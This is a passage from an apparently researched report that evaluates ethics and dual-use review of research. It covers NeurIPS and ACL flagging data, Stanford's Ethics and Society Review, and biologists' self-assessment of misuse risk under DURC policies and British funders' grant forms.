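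NeurIPS accepted only 25.6% of all papers in 2021, and 16% of the 265 flagged ones. At the average rate, about 197 of the flagged papers would still not have been accepted. The actual number was about 223, so the difference to explain is around 25 papers. Bengio and colleagues point out that it's somewhat larger excluding submissions that never reached review.

Ethics reviewers may have changed a few of these decisions, because area chairs could read their comments. But flagged papers were worse on average for other reasons. Some technical reviewers used the flag for badly presented results, and others for suspected plagiarism. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions, some probably after seeing their scores. The figure of 215 appears to be the 265 flagged papers minus the 50 public ones. If so, it includes about 77 withdrawn papers and about 15 that no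 ethics reviewer reviewed.

### Inconsistent flags

Ethics reviewers can change only the papers that someone flags, and flagging is inconsistent. The best evidence is a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more overlap than chance would produce (about 0.6 papers), but whether a paper received ethics review still depended largely on who read it.

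Experts also disagreed when reviewing the same paper. Among papers with two ethics reviews in 2021, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed in about 26%.

Papers that reviewers failed to flag are harder to count. Late in the 2021 process, the organisers searched the submissions for retracted datasets, surveillance and the generation of faces or voices, and found papers that technical reviewers should have flagged. They used a keyword search again in 2022. Such a search can find familiar problems, but it would probably miss a new kind of misuse described in ordinary technical language. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), ordinary reviewers will miss some papers even where a conference has a specialist ethics committee.

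False alarms take up the specialists' time. Luccioni and colleagues report that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers in 2022 but named no type of concern for 115 of them. The organisers checked those 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that a "huge majority" of papers flagged at language-processing conferences arrive without a justification.

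### Figures from later years

NeurIPS has continued to flag a small share of papers. In a retrospective on the 2023 review, its ethics co-chairs reported that 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.77%) were flagged. In the datasets track, the rate fell from 25% to 11% in a year, which the co-chairs saw as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but reviewers could also have become more selective about what they flagged. The retrospective doesn't cover how many papers changed as a result of being flagged.

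At ACL, the main conference on language processing, ethics chairs check flagged papers before assigning ethics reviewers. This check reduced 391 flagged papers to 75 that needed a full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

| Venue and year | Papers flagged | Outcomes that the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
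| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted conditionally |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 or 500 of 10,858, depending on the report | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | None given |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 4 recommended for rejection, 27 with major issues, 24 with minor issues |

At ACL, authors receive their reviews first and then decide whether to enter the paper for the conference. They entered 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethical issues, but only seven of the 26 or 27 with major ones. The ethics reviews may have discouraged some authors from entering, or the papers may also have had poor technical reviews. The conference accepted three of the seven. Its programme chairs then checked that authors of accepted papers had taken the ethics review into account. NeurIPS did not do this for most papers in 2021.

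### What happens after a rejection

Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so rejection doesn't necessarily prevent publication. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied flagged submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of those papers and compared each by hand with the version submitted to ICLR.

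In 217 cases (49%) the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 (34%) they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In the remaining 76 (17%) they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from data, adding safety evaluations or restricting access.

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. This makes the friendly replies at NeurIPS look less reassuring.

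The 17% could overstate or understate the effect of ethics review. The study didn't compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so some of the 76 might have changed anyway. But many flags are mistaken, and the study counts authors who rightly ignored one as having changed nothing. It also leaves out accepted papers, over which reviewers have the most influence, and the 1,411 papers it couldn't trace may include projects that authors gave up because of a flag. Interviews could have helped with this, but only three of the 25 invited authors took part, and one called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

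Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. NeurIPS had a more general rule in 2020, which required authors to declare any rejection in the previous 12 months and summarise what they had changed since. Adding ethics flags to such a rule would be a small change, and would make it harder to avoid an objection by submitting to a different conference.

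### Ethics review compared with authors' own statements

Self-assessment reaches far more papers than ethics review does. About 90% of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 contained a real attempt at an impact statement, whereas ethics reviewers commented on fewer than 3% of submissions in 2021.

Ethics review has more force than self-assessment on the papers it does reach, because authors can ignore their own doubts more easily than a condition of acceptance. In 2021 the chairs required changes to eight papers, verified them, and blocked a ninth paper, while the authors' own statements reported a mitigation in perhaps 17 accepted papers. Both numbers are small, and they don't include authors who quietly fixed a problem because they expected a reviewer to object.

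Authors write a statement before they submit, but ethics reviewers see the paper only afterwards, when the research is usually finished. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the main ethics review for two weeks in July.

Late review is a serious weakness if the harm came from how the researchers collected their data. For misuse, it can still be useful, because much of the danger comes from publishing the result. Bengio and colleagues list attacks on publicly deployed systems carried out without properly warning the organisation responsible, and a reviewer can insist on that warning before the paper appears. But even in 2020, NeurIPS let authors post their papers online before review, and once an attack has been posted, a reviewer who asks for its removal is too late to keep it secret.

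## Stanford's ethics review before funding is released

NeurIPS reviews finished papers, but in 2020 Stanford University began reviewing projects before researchers receive their funding. In its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), grant applicants assess the possible harms of their own project, and a faculty panel then comments on both the project and the assessment. The panel's comments make it fairly easy to see what the researchers left out, but it is hard to tell whether the self-assessment or the panel changed a project.

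### How the review works

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) awards a few large grants and many smaller seed grants to researchers at the university. Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, tell them to describe the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and to consider what would happen if a company outside their control copied the work. Applicants must also give a principle for reducing the risks and show how they have applied it in their design. The organisers added this requirement because researchers in early rounds tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

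A later template, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, includes an example about the risk that a government or an employer will use new sensing algorithms for surveillance. The principle given in response is that control should rest with the people the system senses, so the design decision is to run the algorithm on their devices and keep the data there.

HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it would like to fund. At least two panellists read each one, the first from the project's broad field and the second from a different one. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Researchers receive the comments but not the ratings or the panellists' names. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most, then either clears a project or asks for a response, which can lead to a conversation with one of the chairs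 and to further rounds. This takes one to two weeks, according to the organisers' web page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers' replies can include written commitments to particular mitigations. HAI releases the money only after the process is complete. It keeps the final decision, so the panel can delay a grant or advise against it but cannot refuse it.

### What researchers said after the first year

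In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, which together made up 39% of the proposals. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the evaluation, reports that 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All respondents were willing to submit future projects to the ESR (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%).

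Intervals this wide mean that there were few respondents. If the true share of willing researchers were 87%, the chance that *n* researchers picked at random would all say yes would be 0.87 to the power *n*. The lower end of the interval is the share at which this chance equals 2.5%, so *n* is about 26. The evaluation's charts also contain 26 answers, so the 58% represents 15 people. Narrowing the interval around the 58% to five points on either side would take roughly 375 respondents. The intervals also account only for chance, not for the possibility that researchers on the 12 projects that gave no response found the process less useful.

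Five of the 15 chose "somewhat agree", the weakest form of yes. Of the six respondents whom the panel had asked for a response, four (67%) reported an influence, and the same method gives an interval of about 22% to 96%. Of the 20 whose projects the panel cleared at once, 11 (55%) reported one. If one of the four had answered differently, the first group's figure would have been 50%, lower than the second's. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, later applied the 67% to all 16 projects that had further exchanges with the panel, but the survey did not cover the six large ones.

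The 100% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes the roughly eight of 26 respondents who would return only "if required". Refusing altogether would have meant giving up a source of grants. Everyone who had gone through further exchanges said they would return voluntarily, which is a better sign because the process had required the most work from them.

A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Researchers often revise a plan after applying for money, and nobody asked similar grant-holders outside the ESR whether their designs had changed too. Nobody measured attitudes beforehand either, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of the process from views the researchers already held. The respondents had also just won grants, and colleagues at their own university had built the review and were now evaluating it. As precautions,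 the interviewers came from outside the ESR and HAI faculty, and a co-author who was dean to some of the participants did not analyse the data. Even so, gratitude and politeness probably affected the answers.

The timing may have biased the results in the other direction. Many projects had barely begun, and six of the 16 researchers interviewed could not yet point to a change but expected the process to shape their work. A follow-up survey a year or two later could have checked whether it did.

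### Risks missing from the statements

The panel's comments are better evidence than the survey because they don't depend on how researchers see themselves. Bernstein and colleagues compared each seed project's statement with the comments on it and recorded the risks that only the panel had raised.

| Seed grants | Projects in which the panel raised a new risk | Respondents who reported an influence on their design |
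|---|---|---|
| Panel asked for a response | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Panel cleared the project at once | 18 of 25 (72%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| All | 26 of 35 (74%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

In eight of the ten projects (80%), the panel raised an issue that the researchers had left out. This is the most direct evidence from Stanford of what self-assessment misses. Both groups judged the same projects, so differences between projects can't explain the gap. The researchers also knew their own work best, had been told explicitly to look for risks, and could not get the funding without satisfying the panel.

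Some of these omissions seem to come from misunderstanding the question. Fourteen of the 35 statements discussed matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the organisers, describes, for example, a team developing wearable robots. The team had dealt very well with the risks to people in its experiments, but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise once people wore the robots outside the laboratory.

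Misuse was one of the more common risks that researchers missed. They mentioned dual use in ten of the 35 statements, and the panel raised it as a new risk in eight projects. If none of those eight statements had mentioned dual use, the researchers or the panel noticed it in 18 projects, and the researchers missed it in eight of them (44%). The true share could be lower, because the panel may have added a second form of misuse to a statement that already described one. Neither count includes risks that both the researchers and the panel missed.

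Researchers had sometimes already thought of a risk that their statement left out. They had about a page and were supposed to concentrate on the most important risks. One engineer complained that the feedback kept asking whether the team had considered various things, when it "had thought of most of those things". Two more readers will also nearly always find something to add. The panel evidently considered many of its additions minor, since it raised new risks almost as often in the projects it cleared at once. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence that researchers' statements are incomplete than that 80% of them hid or missed something serious.

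A much larger comparison from the European Union supports the same conclusion. In *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021) examined 4,936 proposals selected for EU research funding on condition that the applicants dealt with ethical problems. Applicants had ticked about 8,000 issues on their self-assessment checklists, whereas expert reviewers identified about 18,300. Applicants were relatively good at recognising familiar issues such as research on humans or animals. They did worse on dual use and misuse, which both groups rarely identified. The median number of issues applicants declared stayed the same from year to year, so there was no sign that they were learning.

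This comparison exaggerates the gap because Buljan and colleagues left out another 3,546 proposals that had no ethical issues or whose applicants had handled them well enough for the experts to approve. They also treated the experts' judgement as correct, without access to the proposals. But the result covers thousands of proposals from many countries, so a few careless people at one university can't explain it.

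### What changed in the projects

The clearest redesign came from a project on buildings that collect data about their occupants and adapt to improve their well-being. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), Sarah Billington, the civil engineer who led the project, said the panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor their staff, a possibility her team had not thoroughly considered. The team started looking for new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and expanded its research to include how people want others to use information about them.

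This is probably also the project behind the largest change reported in the anonymous interviews. An engineer working on buildings said the panel's "pretty strong reaction" had made the team reconsider its approach and put privacy first. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a change in the project's guiding research question, though the engineer said only that the team "might flip" its approach and did not have answers yet. Another interviewee had changed how the project dealt with privacy and dual use, but the evaluation gives no details. A third had changed how the team worked with local experts.

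Other projects ended with promises that would do less to prevent misuse. One team wanted to measure stress at work with noninvasive sensors. In its statement, the team recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology, but promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After meeting with one of the chairs, the team explained how it would protect the data, but still didn't say what should happen once a company was selling the product. The panel accepted the team's promise to describe the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Other researchers may then copy the protections, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can leave them out.

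The panel was more lenient with a team building AI models to analyse remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. The researchers themselves had pointed out that authoritarian states could use such models for mass surveillance. They argued that these states already had the resources to gather their own data, so the project added little to the danger, and they promised to work only on sustainability. The panellists replied that naming a malicious use "does not carry teeth" and questioned the assumption that spies would prefer other data. They made suggestions but did not require the team to respond.

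In a submission to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) describes a later project that came closer to the kind of misuse that worries biologists and chemists. The researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and the examples in the ESR's instructions helped them realise that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. In response, the organisers developed a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

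In this case the review certainly changed what the researchers did. The effect on the algorithm is less clear, because Stanford HAI doesn't say whether the team restricted access, withheld part of the work or altered the tool. The NSF also heard about the case from the people who run the review process, who naturally chose a good example.

In the first year, the panel eventually supported all 41 projects and HAI approved their funding, though at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. The evaluation reports no case of researchers abandoning a project because of the review. But it covers only proposals that HAI already wanted to fund, so it would miss ideas that researchers dropped while drafting the statement. The lack of refusals could mean that the panel improved every risky project enough, or that its standard was low. The remote-sensing case suggests that the standard was sometimes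 low.

Twenty of the 26 survey respondents agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be given the power to reject proposals. An earth scientist said that investigators are often "not qualified to make that decision" about their own work. Several engineers were more wary, and one argued that ethical concerns about a result can make it more important to study. In response to the charge that the ESR threatens academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues point out that a rejection would stop only one source of funding.

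### Separating the statement from the panel

Everyone in the evaluation who wrote a statement also received the panel's comments, so the effect of self-assessment alone is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the 20 respondents whose projects the panel cleared at once, with no further requests. Eleven of them reported an influence, but they had also read the panel's comments, which included a new risk for 18 of the 25 projects in that group.

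The interviews suggest that writing the statement was itself useful. One psychologist had been unaware of some implications of the AI in a project until the statement prompted a conversation with a collaborator. One engineer's team spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. This benefit came before the panel gave any feedback, but it would probably have been smaller without a panel. By contrast, most of the NeurIPS authors whom Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed thought that nobody took their statements into account.

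Other researchers got stuck without outside help. An engineer found it "very difficult" to find weaknesses in their own story and wanted specific questions instead of a general prompt. Four interviewees considered the panel's feedback the most helpful part of the process, and three others said revising their statement in response to it helped most. Three interviewees thought the feedback needed improvement, partly because it didn't tell them which problems were serious.

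In the stress-sensing, remote-sensing and toxicity projects, the researchers had named the possible misuse before the panel saw the proposal, but they lacked an adequate response to it. The panel pushed them for one, with varying success. These cases fit the idea that a written prompt can get researchers to admit a danger, but that an outsider with some control over the money is more likely to get them to act on it. Three examples picked by the organisers can't establish a general rule, especially as the panel also found dual-use risks that other researchers had left out.

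Asking researchers to record any planned changes before they read the panel's comments, and again at the end, would help separate the effect of writing the statement from the effect of the comments. However, knowing that a panel would read the statement would still affect the first answer.

### Later years and other funders

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering over $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI reports that bias was a risk in 80% of the projects and "motivated misuse" in 61%. The misuse figure was at most 51% (18 of 35 projects) in the first year, but both the categories and AI have changed since then. The 61% shows that misuse is a common concern in AI research, but it combines risks from the proposals with risks from the panel's comments, so it doesn't show whether researchers have become better at spotting misuse themselves.

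The submission has no updated version of the 80% or 58% figures, and no count of changed designs or refusals. Bernstein and colleagues had planned to ask grant-holders for a short update in their annual reports. Stanford HAI doesn't report what such updates contained, so there is no public evidence on whether researchers kept their commitments. Some commitments would be fairly easy to check. For example, anyone could read the stress-sensing project's papers to see whether they discuss the privacy protections.

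Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed in August, still put proposals through both a scientific review and an ethics and society review (ESR). The ESR may also have gained influence over funding, because Stanford HAI's *2024 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* call listed its recommendations among the selection criteria. The Stanford Daily reported, without giving a number, that by 2023 some researchers were asking for reviews of projects outside the formal grant process. Those requests are stronger evidence than survey answers that researchers find the advice useful.

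The review is difficult to expand because the panel consists of busy academics. Magnus says that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff or junior researchers could filter the proposals first and perhaps halve the number that faculty members read, since many projects pose no substantial risk. However, faculty panellists raised new risks in 72% of the seed projects that they cleared at once. A filter would presumably remove mostly projects of that kind, and their researchers would lose the faculty's feedback.

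The organisers hoped that other universities would adopt the model, but they named none that had in their 2024 submission. They also wanted the NSF to do something similar. The NSF's question about broader impacts gives applicants little reason to mention harm, a weakness that Prunkl and colleagues see in funders' criteria generally. Stanford HAI therefore proposed adding questions about harm and recruiting reviewers qualified to judge the answers. The NSF had asked for suggestions because the CHIPS and Science Act directs it to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues in its reviews, as UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains. Norway's national research council has introduced an ethics checklist for applicants, according to NREC's *More ethics in research applications*.

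Britain's experience suggests that a funder's policy may not change much inside universities. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the funder behind Owen and Goldberg's nanoscience pilot, published a policy on responsible innovation in 2013. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, found that the idea had become well established within the council before then. It had taken only limited hold among university researchers, because it competed with their institutions' other priorities and their own views of what they were responsible for.

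## Biologists judging whether their own work is dual-use

The assessments at NeurIPS and Stanford covered harm of every kind. Biologists have been asked specifically about misuse since 2005, when three British funders added a question about it to their grant forms. The worry is that someone could use a study of a pathogen to build a weapon. Biology is therefore the most direct test of whether researchers recognise misuse in their own plans, but the organisations that collect the answers have published very little about them.

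### The seven categories and the policies of 2012 and 2014

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that informed people should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, then adopted a similar list. In general terms, it covers work that would:

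1. make a biological agent or toxin more harmful;
2. weaken immunity or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. help an agent resist treatment or escape detection;
4. make it hardier, or easier to transmit or spread;
5. change which hosts it can infect;
6. make a population more susceptible to it;
7. create a new agent or bring back an extinct one.

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes how the list became a procedure. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recognised that people could misuse almost any biological research. In 2007 it therefore proposed a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), for work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The principal investigator, who leads the project, would first judge whether the work qualified, and a committee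 would assess the risks only if the investigator decided that it did. NSABB expected few cases, so it thought the first judgement should not take long.

The proposal went unanswered until late 2011, when two teams submitted papers on the spread of H5N1 bird flu between mammals. NSABB recommended leaving out some details, then reversed itself the following March and supported publishing revised versions. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) attributes several key US policies to this controversy. The first, in March 2012, set up regular federal reviews of research that the government funds or conducts, as DomPrep explains. The second, in 2014, assigned duties to universities and other research institutions.

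The 2014 policy applied to 15 listed agents and toxins. A principal investigator who worked with one had to refer the project to the institution and assess whether it might produce any of the seven effects. A committee of at least five people checked that assessment, decided whether the project was DURC and, if it was, planned how to reduce the risk. The government has since replaced both policies.

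For listed agents, this design depended less on the researcher's judgement than NSABB's original proposal did. Whether a laboratory works with a particular agent is a factual question, and the committee would see the project even if the investigator had answered "no" to all seven effects. But if the agent wasn't on the list, nobody other than the investigator had to review the project.

### How biologists classified their own work

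The best figures on how biologists see their own research come from a 2007 survey by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They invited 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences, and 1,570 completed the questionnaire. *Results of the Survey*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, also includes partial responses.

The questionnaire defined dual-use research as work intended only for good that someone could misapply for bioterrorism. Of the 1,376 active researchers who answered, 215 (16%) said their current work had dual-use potential. When asked about the seven categories, 82 (6%) said that their work fell into at least one. But 30% of those 82 did not consider their work dual-use. The numbers of people can be worked out approximately from the published percentages:

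| | In one of the seven categories | In none of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called their work dual-use | 57 | 158 | 215 |
| Did not | 25 | 1,136 | 1,161 |
| Total | 82 | 1,294 | 1,376 |

If a university asked only the general question and sent every "yes" to a committee, the committee would receive 215 projects but miss 25 of the 82 in a listed category, even though the researchers on those 25 recognised their work in the category descriptions. Asking only about the categories would catch all 82 and give the committee less than half as much to read, but it would miss the 158 projects flagged only by the general question, some of which might matter. The National Academies mention an analysis of a possible attack on the US milk supply, which would not have fitted any of the categories. A form should therefore ask both questions, which in this sample would have produced about 240 projects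 to review.

The 30% is a rough figure, because with 82 people the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 41%, even if they had been a random sample. No outside reviewer examined the projects, so it also isn't a false-negative rate. The National Academies caution that the categories only identify work that deserves an initial review, and that not every experiment in them is dual-use. Some of the 25 may therefore have been right about their own research. However, a screening form is used to decide who gets that initial review, and a researcher who is right loses little when a committee confirms it. The 82 also exclude anyone who failed to recognise that a category applied.

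Another answer suggests that scientists may not know the official lists well. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly. The National Academies estimated that fewer than 10% of life scientists then working could legally handle them. Some respondents probably meant work from before registration became compulsory, or with toxins in quantities too small to require it. People who had worked with dangerous agents may also have been more willing to answer. But the questionnaire didn't include the list, and some respondents may not have known what was on it.

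A small survey at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories found an even wider gap between answers to the general and specific questions. *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences* (Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues, 2008) reports 47 usable responses, more than half from people who had attended a training session on dual-use research. Half of respondents considered their work dual-use, but only 4%, or about two people, placed it in one of the seven categories. The training may have made respondents more willing to call their work dual-use, or national laboratories may do more sensitive work.

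### Changes that researchers made without a mandate

The 2007 survey also asked scientists whether they had changed how they conducted or managed research because someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260 (15%) said they had made at least one change.

| Change | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
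| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Moved out of a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

These scientists acted before the US government required anyone to assess dual use research of concern (DURC), as the National Academy of Sciences emphasised in its press release, *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009). The 15% is therefore a baseline. If a university introduced a form and 15% of its biologists then reported a change, the form might have added nothing. The 15% is also cumulative because the question set no time limit, so a fair comparison would ask about equal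 periods before and after the university introduced the form.

The most common change was also the easiest to make, but 69 people had given up a specific project or experiment. Surveying researchers is one of the few ways to find out about such decisions.

The response rate was low, and people who worried about misuse were probably more likely to take part. But even if none of the people who did not respond had changed anything, 2.6% of the 10,000 invited would have done so, and 0.7% would have dropped a project. That is far more than most specialists expected. In an informal poll at an international biosecurity meeting in 2008, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten scientists in the United States had taken such precautions.

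Some of the abandoned projects may have been harmless or valuable, but the survey didn't ask for details about them. Several respondents wrote that foreign scientists were a security risk, and the committee behind the report worried that this belief explained some of the avoided collaborations. The committee's chair, Ronald Atlas, said the changes might mean that the community was being responsible or that it was overreacting.

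Of the researchers who saw their work as dual-use, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of the others. This is mildly encouraging for self-assessment, because a form that helps people recognise a risk might also lead them to act on it. But the survey can't show whether the recognition or the change came first. Someone who has already cut a passage from a paper for security reasons will naturally describe the research as dual-use. Most of those who recognised a dual-use potential had also changed nothing, perhaps with good reason.

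Before the DURC policies, select-agent rules already required laboratories to register and restricted who could work in them. The National Academies cite an earlier survey for the Stimson Center, a think tank, in which all 28 scientists who responded had ended at least one select-agent project because of the rules. That is too few people to represent the field, and scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The rules also didn't depend on researchers' own judgement of misuse. They made some work more expensive and troublesome, which may deter researchers more than thinking about misuse does.

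Almost 90% of respondents agreed that principal investigators should be responsible for the initial evaluation of their research, while only a minority wanted more federal oversight. This preference makes self-assessment easier to introduce, but it isn't evidence of how well researchers do it.

### The question on British grant forms

The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, announced their policy in September 2005. Times Higher Education's *Research to be terror checked* (2005) reported that applicants would have to identify whether terrorists could exploit their work. BioWorld reported that the funders hoped self-governance would spare them government regulation. This hope gave them a reason to have a visible procedure, whether or not it changed much research.

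Carr (2006) explains in *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities* that the funders told referees, as well as applicants, to consider misuse and gave their committees instructions for handling any concern. Carr, who worked at Wellcome, presented the changes as a way to raise awareness and get people to think about misuse at the proposal stage, but acknowledged that they would not be enough to prevent it.

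The question produced very few cases at Wellcome. Rappert reports that by the end of 2006 the charity had identified three proposals that needed extra security scrutiny and judged that none posed an overall concern. From 2009 to early 2014, it referred two applications to its funding committee because of possible misuse. The committee turned both down because of their scientific merit, not the risk of misuse. Wellcome was spending about £450 million a year when the policy began, so these cases must have come from a very large number of applications.

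The counts include every proposal that received extra scrutiny, whoever raised the concern. They don't show how many applicants declared a risk or how often a referee corrected an applicant's "no". Nor would they include an applicant who read the question, removed an experiment and truthfully answered "no". We can conclude that Wellcome stopped no project for security reasons in those years, but the question may still have had an effect.

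When the three funders restated their policy, they kept the question they ask applicants and called for continuing dialogue with governments and security services (BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust, 2015). BBSRC and MRC, now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), have since revised the policy again. According to UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, a new question was due on grant forms from early 2026. Applicants must consider uses beyond those they intend, and successful applicants may have to give further assurances before receiving the money. The definition of "potential misuse risk" now includes harm from accidental release, so future counts will not be comparable with Wellcome's old ones.

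### Reviews by universities, federal panels and journals

A reviewer's objection can end a project without a formal refusal. The National Academies cite a 2007 *Science* article by Davidson and colleagues on practical experience with dual-use review. In at least one case, researchers withdrew a proposal to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and never pursued it because the review panel had raised dual-use concerns. This effect is better documented than most of the changes in the 2007 survey, and it began with people outside the project. But it is only one case, and researchers may withdraw a proposal because they expect it to be rejected, not because the panel has convinced them that the work is dangerous.

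Journals have published larger numbers. Their reviewers are outsiders too, but they see the research only after it is finished.

| Who screened | What they screened | Cases flagged | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, to the end of 2006 | Grant proposals | 3 | None judged a concern overall |
| Wellcome, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant proposals | 2 | Both rejected on scientific merit |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None rejected for this reason |
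| ASM journals, from 2003 | About 16,000 manuscripts | 3 sent for extra security review | Up to 6 affected |

Accounts differ on how many manuscripts security review affected at the ASM journals. Rappert counts three that received an additional security review. The National Academies count four that authors modified slightly and two that the journals did not publish because the authors would not give their full methods. Either count is fewer than one manuscript in 2,500.

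Researchers sometimes withhold details on their own initiative. In 2013 a team described what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, for which no effective treatment existed. Rappert recounts that the researchers consulted several federal agencies and then arranged with the journal to publish the work but withhold the genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin. A count of rejected papers would miss this case, although a duty to assess misuse is supposed to encourage this kind of restraint.

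### Student safety forms and the Dutch Quickscan

iGEM, the student competition in synthetic biology, requires every team to complete a safety form midway through its project. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, describe four past projects that raised dual-use concerns, and what the teams did about them.

Two teams took potential misuse seriously. One, which wanted to use insects to protect crops, discussed the dangers with local biosafety experts, adopted a safer design and consulted iGEM about how to communicate its results. The other, which had worked on expanding the genetic code, sought expert advice before preparing a safety report. A third team, which engineered microbes to produce a controlled drug, obtained local approval and limited access to its laboratory.

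The fourth team, in 2018, was developing a fungus for pest control. The students built in a safeguard to stop it spreading in the environment but did not address whether someone could apply their methods to more dangerous organisms. iGEM considers the project a near miss and introduced new rules for such work the next year. The students had evidently thought about safety, but the form or their training had not led them to consider misuse as carefully. Stanford's wearable-robot team made a similar mistake.

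Greene and colleagues chose these four projects because they were contentious, so the sample can't show how common either response is. They also didn't compare the teams with others that had no form to complete. iGEM's safety programme or volunteer reviewers, rather than its form, may have prompted the decision to consult an expert.

The Dutch government's Biosecurity Office tried to make the questions more helpful. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) presents an online form with 15 questions about the organism, the knowledge the research would produce, and the consequences of misuse. Researchers answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and each question comes with an explanation and published examples. Anyone who answers "yes" or "unknown" to any question should talk to a biorisk adviser, a member of the institution's staff who can help plan precautions or refer the project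 to a committee.

The Quickscan usefully lets researchers answer "unknown". A researcher who isn't sure whether an experiment could have a dangerous result might tick "no" on an ordinary form, but on the Quickscan that uncertainty leads to a conversation. The Quickscan also asks about specific effects one at a time, which deals with the main weakness of the general question. Vennis and colleagues recommend repeating it when a project changes, when results are unexpected and before publication.

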